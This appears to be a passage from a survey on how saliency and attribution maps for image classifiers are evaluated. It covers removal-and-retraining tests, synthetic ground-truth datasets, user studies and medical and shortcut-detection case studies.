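Retraining avoids testing a network on unfamiliar pictures, but the new network can use evidence that the old one ignored, so the test no longer measures what the old one relied on. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs only by their heads. A map that marks the head is faithful. But if a network retrained on headless dogs learns to use the body, its accuracy hardly falls and the faithful map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant feature is gone, which is why they test several levels of removal.

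The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a map outlines a bird precisely and the program paints the marked pixels grey, the grey silhouette may still show the species. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) lists this leak among ROAR's faults, along with the need for a different network for each method compared.

ROAR also favours blurry maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; 2026 version), Song, Cha and Seo slightly smoothed finished heat maps. Smoothing uses only the map itself, so it can't add information about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a variant designed to reduce information leakage through the shape of the removed regions.

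Random maps show the same bias even more clearly. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. Accuracy after retraining was 71.0% with scattered pixels and 28.2% with the rectangle, although neither mask depended on the network. Scattered missing pixels can be inferred from their neighbours, but a rectangle can remove the bird's whole head. Across the methods in their study, a measure of mask roughness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

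They also prove with a two-pixel example that a map can improve its ROAR score by discarding all its information about the network. Each pixel is black or white at random, and the picture's label is the colour of the first. A map that marks the pixel a network relies on will sometimes mark the second, and deleting that pixel leaves the label readable from the first. A map that always marks the first pixel, whatever the network does, gets a better score because deleting that pixel always removes the label.

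Smoothness may explain part of some earlier ROAR results. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing pixels selected by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did not lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM and extremal masks did much better, and slightly better than the paper's own method, InputIBA. The researchers suspected that smoothness gave them this slight advantage, which disappeared when the InputIBA maps were smoothed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also places Grad-CAM among the best methods on CIFAR-10 and integrated gradients among the weak ones. Grad-CAM's smooth, enlarged grid probably accounts for part of that lead.

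### Deleting one patch from a network that expects it

Hesse and colleagues wanted a test that avoided unfamiliar pictures, leaks of class information and the need for a separate network for each method. They divided each picture into 16 square patches and deleted one at a time. Before the test, they trained the network a little further on pictures, half of which were missing one random patch. Because the missing patch was chosen at random, its position gave no information about the class, and the same network could be used to test every method.

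For each patch m, they add up the attributions inside it, A(m), and measure how far the logit falls when that patch is missing, D(m). The in-domain single-deletion score is the rank correlation of the two lists, averaged over all test pictures:

score = average of ρ( A(1), …, A(16) ; D(1), …, D(16) )

For example, an image with four patches might have attributions of (5, 3, 1, 0) and falls in the logit of (2.0, 2.5, 0.1, 0.3). The map reverses the order of the top two patches and of the bottom two, so it scores 0.6. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one would score 0 on average.

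The extra training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on intact ImageNet photographs only slightly, from 76.1% to 76.9%. It helped more when the most damaging patch was removed from each photograph, raising accuracy from 41.9% to 54.0%.

Integrated gradients with random noise as its baseline was the best general-purpose method for ResNet-50 among the 23 ranked, but it scored only 0.25. Grad-CAM and a close variant also did well. Adding SmoothGrad lowered the score of every method it was combined with, and taking absolute values lowered the scores of the better methods. Integrated gradients did worse with a baseline that matched the colour of the deleted patches than with noise, so matching that colour is not always an advantage.

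The ranking hardly depended on the fill. When the researchers repeated the extra training and the test with random noise or a blurred picture in the holes, the new rankings correlated with the original at 0.99 and 0.96. This is the best evidence so far that much of the trouble with fill colours arises because the network is unfamiliar with them.

Two networks designed to be explainable scored much higher than any method applied to an ordinary ResNet-50. The better of the two, BagNet-33, scored 0.797. It classifies a photograph by adding up evidence from small pieces, so deleting a patch removes roughly the evidence that its map assigns there. This design makes the test easy, but it also means the map accurately shows what the network used. The design lowers classification accuracy, which was 68.4% after the extra training. Among ordinary networks, attribution methods scored higher on VGG-16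 than on ResNet-50 and lowest on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Scores fell as networks got deeper.

The test's main weakness is that it treats the effect of deleting a single patch as that patch's true importance. A map made by blacking out the same 16 patches one by one would therefore score a perfect 1. In the toy picture, single deletions give (0, 0, 0.5), so integrated gradients would get no credit for showing that x1 and x2 matter together. Hesse and colleagues reply that every explanation is an approximation and that there is no single right level of simplicity.

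### Birds with removable parts

Researchers can remove a part from an artificial picture without leaving a hole. The same three researchers published FunnyBirds, a collection of synthetic birds in 50 classes, in 2023. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) explain how it works in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. Each class is a particular combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To find out how much a network relies on the wings, researchers draw the same bird with background in place of the wings and measure how far the score falls. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures resemble ones the network was trained on.

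The planted answer therefore depends on the network. If a network does not use the beak, the beak's true importance is zero, even if the beak would have helped identify the class.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes and tested six methods on a ResNet-50. The similarity score measures how much the map overlaps with the true importances. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the map separates pixels that matter from randomly chosen ones.

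| Method | Similarity (1 is perfect) | AUC (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |

None of the methods comes close to the known answer. LIME is best by one measure and worst by the other because its superpixels separate the bird neatly from the background, but it attributes the prediction to the wrong parts of the bird. Similarity scores varied so much from picture to picture that the standard deviations for the three gradient-based methods were larger than their averages. Kernel SHAP used only 25 altered pictures, far fewer than usual, so its result is little evidence of how well it could perform.

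Methods that alter the picture have an advantage on FunnyBirds because the true answer is the effect of removing something. You reports that on both FunnyBirds and ImageNet, a short version of DECAF, which reveals paired pictures in stages, beat the general-purpose attribution methods it was compared with.

### Shapes on cluttered backgrounds

Domeniconi and colleagues pasted circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The four networks in the study classified the shapes with about 99% accuracy. All six classes share the same backgrounds, so the background can't help with classification, and a heat map that highlights the background is wrong.

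They used the collection mainly to evaluate the usual scores for attribution maps. They ran ten attribution methods, compared every map with the true shape, and checked which scores agreed with that comparison. Average Drop agreed least. It multiplies the picture by the map and measures how much confidence the network loses, so a map that marks every pixel gets the best possible score. Another trivial map, with 0.5 at all but two pixels, did as well on ImageNet as real methods.

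ROAD did much better. The version tested compares the effect of removing the most important pixels first with that of removing the least important first. It doesn't retrain the classifier, and it fills the gaps by blending in the surroundings. It gave the trivial maps low scores and agreed well with the known answers. This is consistent with the finding about blurring, because a score can rank ordinary methods sensibly and still improve when a map is smoothed.

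The planted answer may still differ from what the network uses. A network might recognise a filled triangle by its corners alone, and a map that marked only the corners would then be right but score lower for missing the rest of the triangle.

### Tetrominoes and suppressors

XAI-TRIS, another collection with known answers, contains 64-by-64-pixel images of faint tetrominoes, the four-square pieces from Tetris, hidden in noise. In the simplest version, the network has to tell a T from an L. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses the collection to study suppressors, pixels that carry no information about the class but help the network cancel noise.

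Suppose one pixel contains a signal plus noise, x1 = s + d, and another contains only the noise, x2 = d. The best way to recover the signal is to compute x1 − x2. The gradient of this difference is (1, −1), so the map marks both pixels as equally important, although x2 alone contains no information about s.

PatternLocal starts from a local linear explanation, such as LIME's, and measures how each pixel varies with the explanation's output across similar training pictures. In the example, x1 rises with x1 − x2, but x2 is unrelated to that difference, so the result is (1, 0).

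In most versions of the task that involve interactions or moving shapes, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods. The exception was the version in which the tetrominoes move and rotate and the noise is smooth enough to create suppressors. In that version, two simple edge filters did as well as PatternLocal or better, and both beat integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT, LIME and the plain gradient. The researchers tuned every method's settings against known answers, so poor settings probably don't explain the weaker results. The edge filters did well largely because the shapes have sharp outlines, and they failed on example brain scans with soft artificial lesions.

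Whether marking x2 is a mistake depends on what the map is for. The network uses x2, and changing it changes the score, so a map that leaves it out is missing part of the computation. But a doctor who uses the map to locate disease would be misled if it marked x2. FunnyBirds counts it as correct to mark whatever the network uses, while XAI-TRIS counts only what is related to the class, so a map that is perfect by one test could fail the other.

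### Heat maps for detectors of AI-made images

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, tested heat maps on a task where people might want to use them as evidence. Online shops refund customers based on photographs, and a shop that rejects a photograph as AI-made may have to justify the decision. The researchers assembled 186,527 images, trained detectors on about 80% of them and compared 17 maps with a random one. They blurred each map's highest-ranked regions and measured whether this lowered the detector's score more than blurring random regions did.

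The results depended heavily on the detector. An early version had learned to recognise how image files had been compressed, and after a first repair it classified 96 of 100 locally edited photographs as real. No map beat the random map on that detector. On the final detector, 12 of the 17 maps beat the random map on edited photographs and 8 did on fully generated ones. Two of the 17, a blob in the centre and an edge map, were controls made without the detector, and neither beat the random map.

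| Map | Advantage over random, edited photographs | Advantage over random, generated photographs |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.177 | 0.106 |
| Occlusion (hiding one region at a time) | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.078 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.128 | 0.069 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.119 | 0.069 |
| LayerCAM | 0.025 (unclear) | 0.015 (unclear) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 (unclear) | −0.042 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 (unclear) | −0.016 (unclear) |

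"Unclear" means the 95% interval includes zero. On edited photographs, the three CAM variants were the only real methods that failed. Signs of AI generation are spread across the whole picture, so they may be a bad fit for methods that tend to highlight one compact object.

For the edited photographs, the researchers also knew which region the editing tool was set to change. The blob in the centre matched these regions with an average precision of 0.462, against 0.256 for occlusion, although deleting the areas occlusion marked had a much larger effect on the model's score. The blob matched better partly because people tend to edit the middle of a picture. The requested regions were also an imprecise guide to what had changed, because one of the editing tools typically made about a third of its changes outside them.

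The tests on the final detector used only blurring as the fill, and the paper's occlusion maps are also made by blurring. On the earlier detector, the advantage of the paper's own region-based maps changed sign when the fill was switched from blur to the average colour. The masking methods' lead could therefore be smaller, or disappear, with another fill.

### Why the tests disagree

The table summarises the results by family. "Audit" is the study of AI-image detectors.

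| Family | Scrambled networks | ROAR | In-domain single deletion | Results from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passes | No better than random | Below integrated gradients | Far from the answer on bird silhouettes |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outlines stay | No better than random | Best general method on ResNet-50 (0.25) | Far from the answer on silhouettes, beats random in the audit |
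| SmoothGrad | Passes with shuffled labels | No better than random, but far better if squared | Lowers scores | Beats random in the audit |
| Guided backpropagation | Fails on ordinary tasks, passes on special ones | No better than random | Not tested | Loses to edge filters on moving tetrominoes |
| Grad-CAM and variants | Passes, except by SSIM | Among the best on CIFAR-10 | Does well | No advantage over random in the audit |
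| Masking | Not tested | Extremal masks among the best on CIFAR-10 | RISE below integrated gradients | Leads the audit, but RISE and LIME are far from the answer on silhouettes |
| Attention rollout | Not tested | Not tested | Middling on ViT-B/16 | Third in the audit |

No family of heat map methods passes every test, but some results that seem contradictory are compatible. Scrambling the model's weights tests whether a map depends on them at all. The gradient does depend on them, but it describes the effect of tiny changes to the image, so it can pass that test and still rank pixels badly for ROAR, which removes up to 90% of the image.

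The amount removed also affects whether the sign of an attribution helps. Absolute values do better than signed ones in ordinary deletion tests but worse in the single-deletion test. To find out why, Hesse and colleagues recomputed the map after every step of an ordinary deletion test, so that each map was used only on an image close to the one it was made for. The signed versions of integrated gradients and gradient times input then ranked highest. Their explanation is that an attribution's sign matters most for small changes and its size for large ones.

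Grad-CAM's strong results owe much to the test images and the masking. Its maps are smooth, so masking the highest-scoring pixels removes whole objects at once, which improves its ROAR score. ImageNet photographs also usually have one main object. Grad-CAM loses both advantages when the evidence is scattered across the image.

Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, conclude that the existing tests don't allow a fair comparison because each rests on its own hidden assumptions. One such assumption is about which question a map should answer. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, point out that most tests only check how well a map answers "Why husky?" and neglect "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?". A map that marks four legs and a tail might do well in a deletion test for "husky",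 since removing them lowers the score, but it wouldn't help explain why the network ruled out the Shih-tzu.

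## Experiments with users and cases from practice

A heat map can score well in a deletion test even if people learn nothing about the classifier from it. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to show it to people and measure what those people can do afterwards.

### Learning to predict a classifier

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether heat maps help people predict a classifier's answers. They recruited 1,150 people online, of whom 723 passed the screening. Each participant looked at five pictures with the classifier's answers, then guessed its answers for seven new pictures. They did this three times, learning from 15 pictures in total. Heat maps appeared only during learning, because a map shown in the test could give the answer away.

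The participants fell into eight groups of about 30 for each task. Six groups saw maps from six different methods, and one saw no maps. The last group saw maps of what stands out to the eye, which depend only on the picture and contain no information about the classifier. There were three tasks:

- **Husky or wolf:** The classifier had learned to go by the background, such as snow or grass. It was wrong about half of the pictures shown, so knowing the animals didn't help.
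- **Leaves:** The classifier distinguished two plant families whose leaves have similar shapes, so participants had to notice finer details such as veins.
- **Foxes:** A ResNet50 distinguished kit foxes from red foxes, and again it was wrong about half of the pictures.

The table shows how often participants guessed the classifier's answer correctly, averaged over the three tests. An asterisk marks results significantly better than those without a map.

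| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Uninformative | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient | 66% | 85%* | 60% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 83%* | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74%* | 85%* | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75%* | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82%* | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM's gain of 20 points on huskies and wolves is large for 15 pictures and a few minutes of practice. The plain gradient hardly helped there but was among the best on the leaves. One likely reason is that a coarse map is enough to show a snowy background, but showing leaf veins takes a fine one. Only SmoothGrad helped significantly in both tasks.

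No method helped with the foxes, and the differences among the eight groups were small enough to be chance.

Colin and colleagues conclude from the uninformative maps that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence for this is weak, because accuracy fell by about 3 points on the huskies and 4 on the foxes but rose slightly on the leaves, and the fox result is among those that could be due to chance. The uninformative maps are more useful as a control. Since they didn't help with the huskies, the gains there can't come merely from people paying more attention to coloured pictures.

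### Why the maps failed on foxes

Judging by their deletion scores, the maps were about as faithful on the foxes as in the other tasks, so unfaithfulness doesn't seem to explain the failure on the foxes. On the huskies and leaves, some of the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. Colin and colleagues also estimated how complicated each map was from how well it compressed as a JPEG file. Simpler maps were more useful on the huskies, but complexity didn't explain the failure on the foxes.

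They think the real problem is that a heat map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If a map marks a fox's ear, the reader still doesn't know whether the network responded to its pointed tip, its width or its colour. The marked regions of the two fox species did look much more alike than those of the classes in the other tasks. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three tasks that also differ in many other ways.

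*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) tries to supply the missing "what" by drawing the features relevant to a prediction as a few pen strokes. People interpreted such sketches of facial expressions faster than heat maps. However, the timed test measured how well they could read off the expression the classifier had predicted, not whether they could predict its answer for a new face.

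### The best scores and the most useful map

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME by mathematical metrics and by how much they helped people. The 166 participants were graduates in information and communication technology, and each saw maps from only one method. In each of 12 rounds, they looked at three photographs from one ImageNet class with their heat maps. They then estimated what percentage of that class a ResNet50 classified correctly, and predicted which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

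| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimating accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best on how many of seven metrics | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Guided backpropagation scored best on the metrics, including deletion and the share of the map inside the object's box, but Grad-CAM was the most useful. Grad-CAM's lead over guided backpropagation was significant only for the accuracy estimates. The groups did not differ in trust in the classifier or satisfaction with the maps, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference in usefulness.

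The differences are small, and without a group that saw no maps, the experiment can't show whether any of the methods helped. There is some reason to doubt that they did. ResNet50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so if the test photographs were typical, someone who ignored the maps and always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time, less often than any of the groups.

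Kares and colleagues also looked for metrics that could replace user studies, by checking whether people made better estimates for classes whose maps had better scores. For LIME, people made better estimates for classes with good deletion scores, but worse ones for classes with good insertion scores. For both LIME and Grad-CAM, people did better with maps that changed more under slight noise, which researchers normally count as a fault. With only 12 classes, these patterns may reflect the classes more than the maps, but they are still a poor basis for replacing user studies with these metrics.

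### What people prefer

Ratings are easier to collect than measures of ability. For their study of adversarial training, Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students experienced in computer vision to rate gradient maps from three networks. One had ordinary training, one adversarial training, and the third also blurred its feature maps. The students didn't know which network each map came from. They rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They also picked the most comprehensible of three maps shown side by side.

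| Network | Enough information | Trust | Picked as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial training | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial training with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The students clearly preferred the cleaner maps. But on both image sets in the study, the network with the highest trust rating was about 10 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one. It resists deliberate attacks much better, so it may deserve more trust in that respect, though a reader could not learn this from a heat map. The ratings show that people found the maps convincing, but a test like those of Kares and colleagues would be needed to find out whether the maps helped them tell right classifications from wrong ones.

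### Predicting a neuron

Researchers can test explanations of neurons in the same way, by asking people to predict how a neuron will respond to a new picture. The explanation is usually a set of photographs that activate the neuron strongly, or synthetic images made by feature visualisation. This method starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the neuron's activation.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people examples that activated a feature map strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic examples and 92% with photographs. With no examples, they were right close to 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.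 The samples were small, with 10 people in the first experiment and 23 in the second, but the second confirmed the advantage of photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. The task was deliberately easy, with the two new photographs taken from opposite extremes of the feature map's activation range.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a harder task. The 323 participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and had to say which copy activated a neuron more. One square was placed where it lowered the neuron's activation most, and the other where it left the activation highest. With synthetic images as explanations, participants who passed the quality checks were right 67% of the time, about the same as with photographs. Without any explanations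 they were still right 60% of the time, perhaps because a square over the main object usually lowers the activation more. The explanations therefore added only about 7 percentage points on a question about the effect of a change, which is the kind of question that ablation and masking answer.

Better synthetic images might help more. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) generates images whose activation statistics resemble those of real photographs, and 58 participants found them easier to understand than images from earlier methods. Participants also described images representing whole classes more accurately in their own words. For neurons inside the network, though, they only rated how well the images matched real examples, so the study doesn't show whether they could predict a neuron's activation any better.

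Asking people to choose between two pictures also tends to make an explanation look more helpful than it is. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated such a test but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs that activated the neuron moderately, which give almost no information about it. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, instead of the expected 50%, because the weakly activating examples let them rule out one answer. Raw scores from different networks are therefore not comparable. An earlier study had rated the ResNet-50 as easier to understand than the transformer, but correcting for this effect reverses the order.

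In their main experiment, the researchers used features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons and gave people no answers to choose from. The 377 participants saw examples of a feature and then either clicked where it would be active in a new picture or described it in their own words. In the table, a location score of 50 corresponds to the feature's average activation in the picture, and 100 is perfect. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5 and comes from the description task.

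| Vision transformer | Location score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, even though they were worst at locating its features and their descriptions of those features agreed least. Feeling that one understands is therefore as unreliable for neurons and features as it is for heat maps. Features that were active in a small, compact region were easier to understand, which fits the idea that people need something definite to point at.

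The location scores depend on a pixel method, since RISE maps supplied the correct answers. Scoring the clicks against maps from HSIC, another masking method, gave broadly the same order of models. But a participant who always clicked on the main object would probably also score above 50, so the scores don't show how much people learned from the examples.

The 92% for feature maps and the 82% for Grad-CAM are not directly comparable, because the people in these studies predicted different things. People shown heat maps predicted the classifier's answer, while people shown examples predicted the activation of one of its parts. Predicting the answer from a part's activation also requires knowing how that part affects the logit, which activation alone indicates poorly. None of these neuron studies tested whether understanding a neuron makes people better at predicting the classifier's answer.

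### The horse and the copyright notice

The best-known practical success of heat maps involves PASCAL VOC, a collection of Flickr photographs assembled for an image recognition competition. About one fifth of its horse photographs have a copyright notice in the lower left corner. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) recounts that a classifier had learned to recognise the notice and failed when someone removed it. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers nor the participants spotted the notices for many years.

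*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) shows a photograph of horses that a classifier labelled "horse" correctly only because the image contained a copyright notice. The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Its heat maps put strong positive relevance on the notice and relatively little on the horses. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that people around 1900 believed could do arithmetic but that was reading its master's reactions.

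The evidence is strong because removing the notice confirmed what the map had suggested. Without that test, the bright corner could have been an artefact of the method.

*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* repeats this result with another kind of model, one that learns to separate anomalous pictures from normal ones. This time the researchers were looking for the flaw. They made horses the anomalies, and the heat maps again highlighted the copyright notices. The model also gave high scores to bars, grids and fences, presumably because horses often stand behind them.

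A case like this shows that a heat map can expose a flaw, but not how many flaws the maps failed to expose. Rare flaws are much harder to find this way. If one horse photograph in five has the notice, and the map marks it every time, a viewer who looks at 14 random horse photographs has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a flaw that affects one photograph in a thousand, the viewer would need to look at nearly 3,000 photographs for the same chance, and would still have to recognise the marked spot as a problem.

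### Do heat maps find the lesion?

Doctors can mark where a disease is visible in an image, and researchers can check whether the heat map points to the same place. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested Grad-CAM this way on two networks, the convolutional DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. On 520 findings in X-rays from Stanford Hospital, the brightest point of the map fell inside the outline of the abnormality in 57.5% of cases for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for ViT-B/16. Radiologists asked to mark the most representative point placed it inside the outline in 88.8% of cases.

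Results varied with the hospital and the disease. On X-rays from two hospitals in Vietnam, the hit rates were only 32.7% and 22.4%, even though the targets were boxes, which are generally easier to hit than outlines. On X-rays from the American hospital that supplied the internal test data, DenseNet-121's map hit the target for enlarged hearts 96.4% of the time. The heart is an easy target because it takes up a large part of a chest X-ray and is always in about the same place.

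Other studies report much better agreement. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps for chest X-rays and found that 95% matched the expected region completely or partly. That standard is more lenient than requiring one point to fall inside an outline, and the review included only X-rays that the network had classified correctly. Clinicians could also see that 9% of the maps highlighted artefacts. If the network relied on those artefacts, it classified some X-rays correctly for the wrong reason.

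A heat map can miss the lesion and still describe the network accurately. If a network recognises sick patients by a mark on the film, an accurate map will highlight that mark. A low hit rate therefore doesn't show whether the map is bad or the network relies on the wrong part of the image, though in either case the map is of little use to a doctor who wants to find the lesion.

Few studies measure whether the maps improve diagnosis. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 scans without Grad-CAM and then again with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. The maps had an unusually high hit rate of 91%. Because the radiologists always read the scans without maps first, some of the gain may come from reading the same scan twice. A fairer test would vary the order and include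 a condition where radiologists see the network's diagnosis without a map, since the diagnosis alone might explain the improvement.

### Shortcuts nobody suspected

Confirming a suspected shortcut with a heat map is much easier than discovering one. The husky task is the closest of these experiments to a controlled test of discovery, because participants had to work out the classifier's rule from the examples. Their success with Grad-CAM shows that ordinary people can notice a shortcut from heat maps. However, the task had only two classes, and the shortcut was a background that filled much of the picture. *Sparks of Explainability*, a thesis by one of the researchers behind that experiment, likewise describes heat maps as good enough to find biases in simple settings but not in complex ones.

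Colin, Fel and colleagues review an earlier study with a stricter design that used artificial pictures. Its researchers chose which attributes would bias the classifier, then asked people to identify them. The study tested counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a picture, and concept-based explanations, and people did no better with either than with no explanation. This suggests that a correct explanation can fail to reveal a bias to people who don't know what to look for, but it doesn't settle whether heat maps would help.

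Some shortcuts can't show up as a bright spot on a saliency map. For example, one network took the absence of a patch as a sign of skin cancer, and the early detector of AI-made images used file compression to classify pictures.

Neuron ablation has the opposite strength, because researchers can measure a network's behaviour before and after removing filters, as Ghorbani and Zou did when they repaired a face classifier. But to rank the filters, they needed a dataset on which the fault already showed, so this kind of search can locate the filters behind a known fault but can't give the first hint of one. Looking at what the important filters respond to sometimes can, as when a filter for arms turned out to matter for recognising dumbbells.

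## Pixels and neurons studied on the same prediction

All the results for the toy picture (1, 1, 1) explain the same score of 1.5, but they look very different.

| Method | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the score change when this pixel changes slightly? | x1: 0, x2: 0, x3: 0.5 |
| Hiding one pixel | How far does the score fall without this pixel? | x1: 0, x2: 0, x3: 0.5 |
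| Showing one pixel | What score does this pixel reach alone? | x1: 1, x2: 1, x3: 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley value | What is this pixel's share of the score? | x1: 0.5, x2: 0.5, x3: 0.5 |
| Neuron set to zero | How far does the score fall without this neuron? | h1: 2, h2: −1, h3: 0.5 |
| Neuron set to its mean | How far does the score fall if this neuron is at its average level? | h1: 1, h2: −0.5, h3: 0.25 |
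| Conductance | How much of the score came through this neuron as the picture faded in? | h1: 2, h2: −1, h3: 0.5 |

The pixel x1 gets 0, 1 or 0.5, depending on the method. All three numbers are correct because x1 and x2 are redundant, so either is enough without the other. The 0.5 comes from the last pixel method, which splits their combined 1 point between them. Someone who wants to know whether a speck of dirt over x1 would change the score needs the 0, but the 0 would mislead someone looking for all the evidence in the picture.

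The two ablations give different results because they use different reference values. Only the results from setting neurons to zero are comparable with the pixel shares, because all three neurons are zero on the black picture used as the pixels' baseline.

None of the pixel methods in the table gives a negative number, although h2 lowers the score by 1, because x1 and x2 each feed both h1 and h2, and a pixel's number includes only the net effect. Hiding x1 has no effect while h2 is working. With h2 switched off, the score is 2.5, and hiding x1 lowers it to 1.5. So h2 is the part of the network that makes x1 redundant, which neither the pixel test nor the ablation could show alone.

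### Costs and weak points

| | Gradient map | Integrated gradients | Masking | Neuron ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Nothing | The whole picture, in steps | Parts of the picture | Part of the network |
| What the answer is about | Sensitivity to each pixel | Each pixel's share of the score | The effect of having or losing a region | The effect of losing a neuron |
| Scope | One picture | One picture | One picture | One picture or a dataset |
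| Cost | One forward and one backward pass | 20 to 300 of each | Hundreds to thousands of forward passes | One forward pass per neuron |
| Reference value | None | Baseline picture | Fill colour, blur or invented content | Replacement activation |
| Typical failure | Misses saturated pixels | Misses pixels that match the baseline | The network reacts to the mask | Misses neurons that others can replace |

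Ablation takes little compute for a single layer of 512 neurons but much more for a whole transformer. Testing all 36,864 hidden units of the base vision transformer takes more than four times as many runs as a RISE map with 8,000 masks. Conductance avoids the need for so many runs.

Masking pixels and ablating neurons both put the network in conditions it was not trained on, and both miss redundant parts. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

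### Reaching the same score by another route

The insertion test adds pixels in the order a heat map ranks them and tracks the class probability. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) asked whether the added pixels produce the prediction through the same neurons as the original photograph. They call it pathway rerouting when the pixels produce it through different neurons.

They first built maps that do as well as possible on the insertion test. Their program learns five masks, which keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the photograph, with each mask inside the next larger one. For a mask α that should keep a share s of the N pixels, it minimises

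−f(α ⊙ x + (1 − α) ⊙ R) + β × |Σ α − s × N|

where f is the logit, x the photograph and R a plain colour that fills the gaps. The second term penalises masks of the wrong size. The average of the five masks is the heat map. On ImageNet, these maps had an insertion score of 0.729 for VGG16 and 0.849 for ResNet50, while the best established method reached 0.487 and 0.566. To the eye, the maps were scattered fragments.

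The second step finds the channels that supported the original prediction. Using the intact photograph, the program sets to zero the channel in the last feature block whose removal lowers the class probability most. It keeps that channel at zero while it searches for the next one, and continues this way until the probability has halved. Because the removals accumulate, the search can find channels that would seem unimportant if removed alone.

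In the third step, the program repeats the insertion test with those channels switched off throughout and computes

ρ = insertion score without the channels / insertion score with them

If ρ is 0.4, 40% of the score remains. A ρ close to 1 means that the score for the inserted pixels barely depends on the channels that the photograph's score depended on.

ρ was 0.793 on VGG16 and 0.822 on ResNet50 for the optimised masks, and between 0.33 and 0.46 for all the other maps, including Grad-CAM, RISE and integrated gradients. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed any method's score, so the number of channels doesn't explain the drop. The gap also persisted at two earlier layers of VGG16 and with stricter or looser stopping points.

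Some of the gap may come from the softmax. The masks maximise the logit, but the test measures the probability, which hardly falls when one class is far ahead. Suppose the class leads its only rival by 2 points on the photograph and by 6 on the masked picture, and the ablated channels contribute 2.5 points to each lead. Ablating them lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.38 on the photograph but only from 0.998 to 0.97 on the masked picture. The ratio for the masked picture is 0.97, although the network used the channels in the same way on both pictures.

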